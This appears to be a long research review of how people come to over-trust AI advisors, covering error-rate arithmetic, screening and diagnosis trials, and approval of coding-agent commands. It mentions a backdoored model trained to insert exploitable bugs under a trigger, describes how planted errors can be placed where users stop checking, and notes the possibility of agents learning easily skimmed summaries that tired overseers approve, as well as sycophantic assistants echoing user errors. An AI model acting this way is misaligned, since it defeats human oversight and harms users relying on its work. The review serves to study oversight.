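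A heavier workload should speed up the decline. On the attention view, people get into the habit of neglecting the advisor's evidence only when something else needs their attention. On the rational view, each check becomes a bigger loss because it takes time from other work. The ideal checker in the earlier example stopped after 192 clean cases when a missed error counted as a loss of 1,000 and a check as a loss of 5. If a second task raises the loss from a check to 10, the same person stops after 95.

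The two views make different predictions when the user has no other work but checking takes a lot of effort. The rational view predicts that users will check less over time, because the effort eventually outweighs the benefit. The attention view predicts that they will keep checking, at least for the length of an ordinary experiment, as people did when they had only the gauges to watch. Those people could check with a glance, though, so the 1993 result may not hold when a check takes five minutes.

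Perhaps the best test is to raise the stakes, as extra pay would in the flight simulation. An ideal checker who has stopped checking should start again once they learn that the next answer matters more, while a user who skips checks out of habit should be slower to change. An experimenter would need to record both whether users open the evidence and whether they catch the error, because on the attention view people may return to the source and still miss the contradiction.

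*Adaptable Automation Transparency* provides some evidence that people check advice rationally. In its experiment on managing uninhabited vehicles, people verified automated advice more often, and rejected wrong advice more successfully, when a bad decision carried more risk. The experiment does not show whether higher stakes would have the same effect on someone who has accepted an advisor's answers for a year. The user would also have to realise that the stakes had risen, and people who ask routine questions all day may not notice when one matters a great deal.

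Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about laboratory results suggest another prediction. If skilled people know where their tools fail, an experienced accountant's checking should decline mostly on the kinds of question the advisor handles well and stay high on the others, while a newcomer's should decline on every kind. Researchers could test this by recording checks separately for each kind of question, since an overall checking rate would hide the difference.

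Trattner also predicts that the advisor's record will stop mattering if users cannot do the task by copying. Someone asked whether a study supports a claim can repeat the advisor's verdict, but someone asked which change to the study would reverse the verdict has to examine the evidence, because the verdict does not contain the answer. This works if the advisor gives only verdicts, but someone with an ordinary chatbot could ask it the harder question too.

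Colleagues could also influence overreliance, although the older experiments mostly tested people one at a time. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who could solve each task alone, accept an AI system's answer or verify it. An overreliance index, which weights unchecked use by the size of the answer's error, was about 0.30 when colleagues' unchecked use had no influence and about 0.51 when seeing it made doing the same more attractive. The simulation assumes this influence, so it predicts more overreliance in offices where people copy each other but doesn't show that they do.

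### Why experience overstates reliability

Suppose a user asks an advisor 20 questions a day, 1 answer in 200 is wrong, and the user notices 1 error in 5. The advisor then gives a wrong answer about once every 10 working days, and the user notices one about once every 50. If errors occur at random, the chance that the user notices no errors in the first 100 answers is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90 percent.

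| Questions asked | Working days | Errors expected | Chance of no error | Chance that the user has noticed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 61% | 90% |
| 500 | 25 | 2.5 | 8% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 0.7% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 25 | Practically none | 0.7% |

After ten weeks, more than a third of these users will never have noticed an error, although nearly all of them will have received at least one. About a quarter will have noticed two or more. Colleagues with the same advisor and the same habits could therefore disagree about how good it is because of luck.

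With more experience, a user's estimate of the advisor's error rate depends less on chance, but it remains biased by the errors they don't notice. A user who counts every answer without an obvious problem as correct will, after several years, settle on an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, a fifth of the true figure. They can't correct this by multiplying by five, because they don't know what share of errors they notice. They can't work it out from experience either, because they counted the errors they missed as correct answers.

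Biswas builds this asymmetry into the simulation. The simulated people learn the truth about an answer only if they verify it, while an answer they accept unchecked gives them a weaker signal that makes the AI system look better than it is. This bias grows as people become less careful. If the user in the example starts noticing only 1 error in 20, the apparent error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000, even though the advisor hasn't changed.

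The rational view has difficulty when a user's experience understates the error rate. Suppose a missed error costs this user 2,000, a deliberate check costs 5, and the check reveals 97 percent of errors. Under the checking rule, checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.26 percent of answers are wrong. The true rate is 0.5 percent, so the user should check every answer. But their own experience suggests a rate of 0.1 percent, so they will check none. Their decision is reasonable given what they believe, but it is still wrong. A supporter of the rational view could fairly reply that an ideal user would allow for errors they had not noticed, but that requires them to estimate something they have never observed.

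Noticing an error should make a user start checking again, though the checking may not last. If the user checks every answer for the rest of that day and the next, 20 in all, there is about a 90 percent chance of finding no other error, which would give the user fresh evidence that the advisor is fine. Bahner's students had another silent failure to catch within about 20 minutes, but users of a dependable advisor will usually wait much longer for one.

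The user could avoid the bias by thoroughly checking a random sample of answers, whether or not they look suspicious. But this is impractical for one person when errors are rare. If 1 answer in 200 is wrong, the user would have to check 598 answers to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. At one answer each working day, that would take nearly two and a half years, and the company will probably have replaced the advisor by then. An organisation could check as many answers in 20 working days if thirty colleagues each checked one a day and pooled their results.

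### When the average hides weak spots

Real advisors are much more likely to get some questions wrong than others, though the discussion so far has assumed an equal chance of error on every question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four that required the same skill but varied names, order or layout. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86 percent on this measure.

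If errors were random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 percent of the time (0.97<sup>16</sup>). The models did much better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions that they got wrong nearly every time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, had, on average, a 97.9 percent chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5 percent chance of answering it correctly all four times. Asking this model again would expose hardly any of its errors on these questions, since it would usually be wrong again. When the model is wrong, a user who treats agreement between two tries as a check is likely to be reassured by a repeated mistake.

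Success on similar questions was also a weak guide. For the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions, and the model got the other three right on all six tries. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. The models failed on that version in 78 of 108 tries, and on the other three versions 11 times in total. A user who had tried only those three would have had good reason to trust the models with the fourth.

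Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions to catch models out and kept only those that at least one model in their trial panel had failed, so the error rates are no guide to everyday questions. The models were most accurate on the mathematical questions and least accurate on the visual ones, the reverse of the pattern for people. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Users who check the answers to questions they would find difficult may therefore overlook those the model is more likely to get wrong.

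An AI advisor can fail at tasks that people find easy. This mismatch could also help users, because some of the advisor's weak spots are easy to check. For example, a person who looks at a picture can count the mugs in it in seconds. But the person has to look, and an easy question seems to need checking the least.

Unevenness changes what the user in the worked example ought to do. Suppose that 19 of the 20 daily questions are routine, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and one is unusual, with an error rate of 8.1 percent. The average is still 1 wrong answer in 200. With the same costs as before, the daily results would be:

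| What the user checks | Cost of checks | Loss prevented on average | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 answers | 100 | 194 | 94 |
| Only the unusual answer | 5 | 157 | 152 |

Checking everything is better than checking nothing, but checking only the unusual questions is better still, and it covers 81 percent of the errors. This is the best case for the skilled user, and the railway signallers who understood their automation and left it alone more often may have been doing something similar. It depends entirely on recognising the unusual questions, and only five of the first 100 would be unusual. The advisor has about a 66 percent chance of getting all five right, so most users would begin with no sign that these questions were different.

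Users may also fail to judge an AI advisor's reliability separately for each subject. Foroughi's participants seemed to form one impression of three displays with very different reliabilities, even though the displays were visibly separate. An AI advisor answers questions about tax, medicine and spreadsheets in the same window and the same tone, which may make separate judgments harder.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) shows how a better model can give worse results in practice, because people generalise from the answers they have seen when they decide what else to ask. In a hypothetical set of 100 easy questions and 50 hard ones, a person working alone gets 80 percent of the hard ones right. A weak advisor gets 90 percent of the easy questions right and fails so plainly on hard ones that people do those themselves, which leaves 10 + 10 = 20 errors. A stronger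 advisor is better at both kinds, getting 92 percent of the easy questions and 60 percent of the hard ones right. If its fluency persuades people to hand over both kinds, they end up with 8 + 20 = 28 errors.

### When errors are not random

The machine's errors and the person's misses may fall on the same cases. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, works this out for software, using a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for programs written by independent teams. Let *b* be the chance that the machine makes an error on a given case and *t* the chance that the checker would miss it. Both vary from case to case. The average rate of uncaught errors is

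average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance measures how far the AI's error rate and the user's chance of missing an error rise and fall together. It is positive if the AI tends to make more errors on the questions where users are more likely to miss them. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with an error rate of 0.2 percent and a 20 percent chance that the user misses an error. The other half are hard, with an error rate of 1.8 percent and an 80 percent chance of a miss. Multiplying the averages, 1 percent and 50 percent, gives 0.5 percent of answers with an uncaught error. The actual figure is 0.74 percent, almost 50 percent higher.

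A manager who tests staff with planted mistakes could easily overestimate how many of the advisor's own errors they catch. If the planted mistakes are spread evenly over easy and hard questions, the staff will miss half of them, but they will miss 74 percent of the advisor's own errors because most of those are on hard questions. Ghanem proposes comparing the two miss rates to measure how independent a checker is of the machine. A person becomes less independent by reading the advisor's answer before forming a view, because it may lead them into the same error. A second AI model trained on similar data may also fail on the same questions as the advisor.

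An advisor's record may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on high-stakes questions. Users tend to start with minor questions and move on to more important ones as their confidence grows, so they base their trust mostly on answers to minor questions. A thousand correct answers about meeting times and spelling are very little evidence that the advisor will be right about a merger contract. If the important questions are also less common and less like the model's training data, its accuracy on them could be far below its average.

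An advisor's good record may belong to a model that has since been replaced. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their tests, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A replacement will probably be better on average, but it can fail on different questions, so a user who has learned the old model's weaknesses may check the wrong answers.

The hardest case is an error that somebody has introduced deliberately. Ghanem cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to insert exploitable bugs into code when a particular condition was present. The model kept doing this after safety training. A user who never encountered the condition could have received excellent code from that model for years.

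A good record would not help the user detect sabotage that takes effect only under a condition that has not yet arisen, though it can help in judging how often an advisor makes ordinary errors. Suppose the user wants to know whether an advisor is wrong in 0.1 percent of answers or in 1 percent, and has had 1,000 answers without noticing an error. If the user notices every error, such a record is about 8,500 times as likely with the better advisor, which practically settles the question. If the user notices 1 error in 5, it is only about 6 times as likely. But the record is equally likely with an honest advisor and an otherwise identical one sabotaged in this way, so it should not change the user's estimate of the probability of sabotage.

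Random spot checks are useful against repeated tampering but are unlikely to catch a single planted error. A user who checks one answer in 20, with a 97 percent chance of spotting an error in a checked answer, has only a 4.85 percent chance of catching it. If an attacker plants 20 errors, the same routine has a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. An attacker who knows the user's habits can reduce the chance of detection further by planting errors in answers to a kind of question the user no longer checks.

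When one wrong answer could do great damage, the user needs a reason to check that does not depend on the advisor's past accuracy, such as the size of the possible loss. On every view of complacency, a person who has accepted several thousand good answers will find it difficult to act on that reason.

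## What studies of people using AI advice have found

In several studies, AI advice raised people's average accuracy but made them more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong. In most of these studies, the AI erred often or people used it only briefly, unlike in daily work with an advisor that is nearly always right. The predictions about advisors with long error-free records therefore remain largely untested.

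### Raters judging AI behaviour

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI help makes people better at overseeing AI. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. Raters decided, for instance, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was being deceptive or whether an answer was factually correct. At least three people judged each item in each of three conditions, and the researchers took the most common answer as the group's answer.

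In one condition, raters had no help. In another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave them its three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the third, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table compares the groups' accuracy on items that each model got right and items it got wrong when tested separately. The figures for items the AI got right can be calculated from the other figures.

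| Help given | All items | Items the AI got right | Items the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | About 76% | 36.7% |
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | About 84% | 20.6% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | About 78% | 36.2% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | About 89% | 21.8% |

Sonnet's help barely changed overall accuracy, but raters who had it were right on only about a fifth of the items Sonnet got wrong, compared with more than a third for raters without it. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3 percent of all items, and raters without help were right on another 12.7 percent, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78 percent. With Sonnet's help, the share that only the raters got right fell to about 7 percent, and the best possible score fell to about 72 percent.

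Help from either Sonnet or Gemini raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a dataset about bias and fairness. On detailed plans, accuracy rose when the plans were safe but fell when they were unsafe, from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's help and to 84.9 percent with Gemini's. An organisation that uses people to stop dangerous plans would probably not consider the gain on safe plans worth the loss on unsafe ones.

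Offering alternatives did little to protect raters from the AI's mistakes. On the deception dataset, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on its list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they were not simply deferring to it. Sonnet may have given more convincing reasons for the answers it ranked higher. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on a dataset about cultural knowledge it filled in 96 percent of the smaller questions itself, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

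Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational and do not claim that the help caused the differences. They classified items by the answer each model gave when tested alone, which was not always the advice raters saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web when tested alone but not when helping people, so some raters may have received wrong advice on items the model had got right.

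The AI in this study was also far from reliable. The researchers chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 percent, to leave room for people to contribute. Sonnet's list raised accuracy by 7.3 points on items Sonnet got right and lowered it by 16.1 points on items Sonnet got wrong. These effects would cancel out for a model that was right about 69 percent of the time. If the same effects held for a model that was right 95 percent of the time, raters' accuracy would rise by about 6 points overall, but they would still correct only a fifth of the model's errors.

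### A first error after a few good answers

Very few experiments vary an AI advisor's record and then test how people handle its first error. The closest are in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them by text with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

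The table gives the share of students who adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, students were unsure about the question, and the advisor's answer was right for some of them and wrong for others. In the third, students had answered the question correctly with an average confidence of 95 percent, and the advisor's answer was always wrong.

| Experiment | Students learned the right answer after each conversation | Followed the advisor after four right answers | Followed the advisor after four wrong answers |
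|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third (420 students) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third (420 students) | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the advisor's record made no significant difference. Students followed an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row about as readily as one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors. These students resemble the user in the previous section, who counts every answer without an obvious problem as correct.

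In the third experiment, some students received four right answers from the advisor before its first error. When that error came, two thirds of those who had been getting feedback gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of, compared with 38 percent of those without feedback. With roughly 50 students in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing the advisor proved right apparently made students more likely to follow its first error.

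These students had good reason to give way, though. The advisor had already disagreed with each of them twice, both times about an answer the student was confident of, and had been right both times. Complacency is a poor description of their behaviour, since they had no source to check and had just discussed the question with the advisor.

The advisor's arguments also mattered. The third experiment included groups who saw only a one-line message stating the advisor's answer. Among those who received feedback and had a previously perfect advisor, 25 percent followed the wrong message, compared with 67 percent who followed the wrong advice in conversation. The older experiments have no comparable result because an engine gauge doesn't present arguments. However, the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible, even with false information, which developers of ordinary advisors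 would not normally do.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3 and 45.5 percent, but they still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures average over all 12 errors, so they do not show whether the first was the hardest to catch.

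*Adjust for Trust* (2025) also had people make 30 decisions in a row, but its AI systems were right only 71 or 64 percent of the time. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied the number of errors people saw (one, three or five) and whether they were on easy or hard tasks. It cites a finding by Papenmeier and colleagues that people think a model is less accurate if it fails on tasks described as easy, so the kind of first error may matter as well as its timing. But none of these experiments moved the first error earlier or later while keeping everything else the same, and none had an error-free run longer than ten cases.

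### Two findings from breast screening

Findings on whether computer aids help in breast screening seem to conflict. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested an older aid that marked suspicious areas on X-ray images. Twenty readers used it on 60 sets of mammograms, half of which showed cancer, and 19 other readers judged the same sets without it. Readers with the aid found 21 percent of the cancers it had left unmarked, while readers without it found 46 percent of those same cancers. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they added the group without the aid later to clarify unexpected results from the first.

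In a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden, screening with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

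Both findings can be true, because an aid's overall effect depends on how often it misses a cancer. In a study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers working alone found 46 percent of the cancers the aid did not mark, and readers using the aid found 21 percent of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the aid also raises detection of the cancers it does mark from 78 to 88 percent.

| Share of cancers the aid marks | Found without the aid | Found with the aid |
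|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.0% | 54.5% |
| 71% | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| 90% | 74.8% | 81.3% |

If the aid marks 90 percent of cancers, readers using it find 9 percent more of all cancers among those it marks and 2.5 percent fewer among those it misses. A trial that recorded only the total would show a net gain of 6.5 percent, even though readers found less than half as many of the unmarked cancers as they would have without the aid. Alberdi and colleagues' test was closer to the first row, because they deliberately chose cases so that the aid was wrong about half of the cancers. Their result is therefore useful for understanding how people handle the aid's errors, but not very useful for deciding whether a hospital should buy it.

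In the Swedish trial, according to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Second readings therefore went to the scans where they were more likely to find something. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that this approach reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 percent.

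The trial's detection rate depends on the AI's marks, its sorting of scans and the radiologists' own reading, so it cannot show how well the radiologists did on cancers the AI missed. A radiologist who relied heavily on the marks could still have contributed to the better result.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Randomised trials have also tested how physicians respond to wrong advice from language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the original advice, and the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

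Physicians whose AI advice contained planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group, after statistical adjustment, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct 18.3 points less often. These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups performed equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points in reasoning and 37 in first-choice diagnosis. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70 percent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

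The trial compared physicians given flawed AI advice with physicians given good AI advice, so it does not show whether those with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that in a study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy well below its level without advice, while correct advice greatly improved it.

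Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined what makes physicians accept a wrong answer. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

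Physicians' resistance to bad advice depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported it. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. They had examined the evidence, as careful users should, but it misled them.

Trusting the sources was still sensible on average. When most of the physicians who judged a question thought that a source supported the model's answer, the model was right 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent otherwise. Checking sources this way catches many errors but misses those that come with a convincing source. But the groups of 23 and 25 are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random. Questions on which a source seemed to support a wrong answer may have been harder.

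People may also be unable to tell when advice has harmed them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change, so how influenced a student felt did not indicate whether the AI had helped or harmed their accuracy.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result. In this trial, a statistical classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers took this as evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. The trial is useful because it involved real patients and physicians doing their normal jobs. But the test looks for a consistent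 difference between the two sets of notes, so it could miss a few copied errors. It would also find no difference if the chatbot usually wrote what the physicians would have written anyway.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Many AI agents that edit files or run commands ask the user to approve actions first, which puts the user's job somewhere between taking advice and supervising a machine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so this figure alone does not show that users have stopped reading the requests. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for a whole task.

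Anthropic paid for a study to test whether 1,053 professional testers would notice a dangerous request. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Both the attention view and the rational view predict this decline after a run of harmless requests. But testers who received more than 50 requests may have clicked through fastest from the start. All the testers knew they were in a study and were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which gave it an interest in finding that people review badly. Even so, 13.6 percent is so low that many real users probably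 miss dangerous commands too.

Usage data suggest that people approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users in an earlier Anthropic study let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. The site jc-aiwiki, which summarises the study, puts the figure at over 40 percent for users with 750 or more sessions. But it also reports that interruptions rose with experience, from 5 percent of the agent's turns to about 9 percent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual.

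If that description is right, these users may not be complacent. They could be putting less effort into routine commands and more into important steps, like the skilled user who checks only unusual questions. Checking less leaves a user worse off only if more harm gets through as a result. Judging that requires knowing how many errors the agent made and how many of them the user stopped, and approval and interruption rates don't measure either.

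The rise in interruptions also has less flattering explanations. Once users stop approving each action and let the agent run, they can no longer object by refusing an action and have to interrupt instead. This change alone would produce some increase, even if people objected no more often. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes. And users who found the agent unreliable may have given up before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

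Rejected plans are slightly better evidence that users check in the right places, because they come from the same population of users as the 97 percent approval rate. People seem more willing to object to a readable plan than to a single command. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39 percent rejection rate does not measure how often they detected errors.

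### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper is based on other people's research and reports no new experiments.

Some researchers argue that an agent's user must pursue their own goal while judging a stream of actions that arrives faster than anyone can read it. After many requests for approval, the user stops paying close attention. Because the agent does the work, the user also gets less practice and loses the skills needed to recognise a mistake. Developers may also treat approvals as a sign of success and use them in training. Agents could then learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve, which would weaken oversight further.

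The evidence for these steps is uneven. The drop in refusals among Anthropic's testers fits the claim about fatigue, but it happened within a single session, and a rest might have reversed it. Some of the evidence of lost skill comes from people who were using AI but not overseeing an agent, such as the participants in a study of brain activity during essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as only a potential one.

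They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent has the user authorise steps in a long plan as it unfolds. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

The Swedish screening trial is probably the strongest evidence against Mitchell and colleagues' broader worry that overseeing AI gradually weakens people's abilities. It recruited women over some 20 months, and screening with AI found more cancers while reducing the radiologists' workload. But the radiologists still spent their days reading scans, while someone who only approves an agent's commands may hardly write any code. The trial also measured the performance of the whole system, not the radiologists' skill without AI. It therefore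 doesn't refute the worry, but it does show that people can use AI every day without the combined result getting worse.

The rise in interruptions among experienced users counts more directly against the claim, because worn-down overseers should interrupt less over time. But for the reasons already given, it is weaker evidence. A better test would give experienced users and newcomers the same session with the same planted errors, both with and without the agent's help.

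### Remedies that researchers have tried

Telling people whether the advice was right has one of the largest measured effects. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, feedback reduced the share of students who followed a consistently wrong advisor from 48 to 21 percent. But it also increased the share who followed a previously perfect advisor when it made its first error, from 38 to 67 percent. Feedback helps people learn how good an advisor is on average, so they are more likely to follow a usually reliable advisor when it is wrong. Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer soon after the advice is given, and people often seek advice because no one knows the answer.

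Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. Chanda's physicians and Jones's students all did this, and many still gave up correct answers. Neither study had a group who saw the advice first, so deciding first could still have helped somewhat. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians who used AI for a first opinion and those who used it for a second both diagnosed better than physicians with conventional resources. Deciding first takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

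Deciding first can also backfire if people tell the AI what they decided. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items with an assistant's help, and the assistant often repeated their mistakes, so its advice was not an independent check. The more of a user's errors it repeated, the worse its advice and the user's final ranking were. In the same experiment, a lesson in AI literacy had no significant effect on final accuracy.

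Showing users how confident the AI is has had mixed results. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested this with an aid that advised students which way to turn a simulated ship and was right on 28 of 32 turns. Showing its confidence ratings brought no benefit. Explaining beforehand which factors the aid considered seemed to help, since students followed its advice more often and steered more safely than those in an earlier study. However, this comparison is between separate experiments, and following a mostly correct aid more often doesn't show that students could spot its errors.

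An AI's confidence ratings can help people find its errors only if the ratings tend to be lower when it is wrong. Shi and colleagues compared the models' confidence in right and wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, Sonnet was more confident in the right one about 73 percent of the time and Gemini about 68 percent, while chance would be 50 percent. The researchers also tried hundreds of rules that used confidence to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. Even the best rule for each setting was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

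Explanations do not reliably protect people from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. A more promising approach is to show people the evidence without the AI's conclusion. Shi and colleagues report that Jain and colleagues found more appropriate reliance when raters saw search results and evidence in this way. The drawback is that raters then have to reach the conclusion themselves, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

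Planted errors are so far better established as a way to measure how carefully people check AI output than as a way to make them more careful. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command showed that testers seldom looked closely, but nobody tested whether encountering the command made them more careful afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an employer could respond to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining, but they do not estimate how much this would help. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure may stop measuring what it should once it becomes a target. The life-support experiments also suggest that people would learn mainly to catch the kinds of error their employer plants.

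An organisation can also stop relying on people for some checks. When Anthropic showed testers dangerous commands, they refused 13.6 percent, while its automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through (about 5 percent), so adding their review would have caught very little more. Their misses overlapped with the check's, as Ghanem warns can happen. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. People may do that better if they no longer have to approve hundreds of routine commands a day, but the study did not test this.
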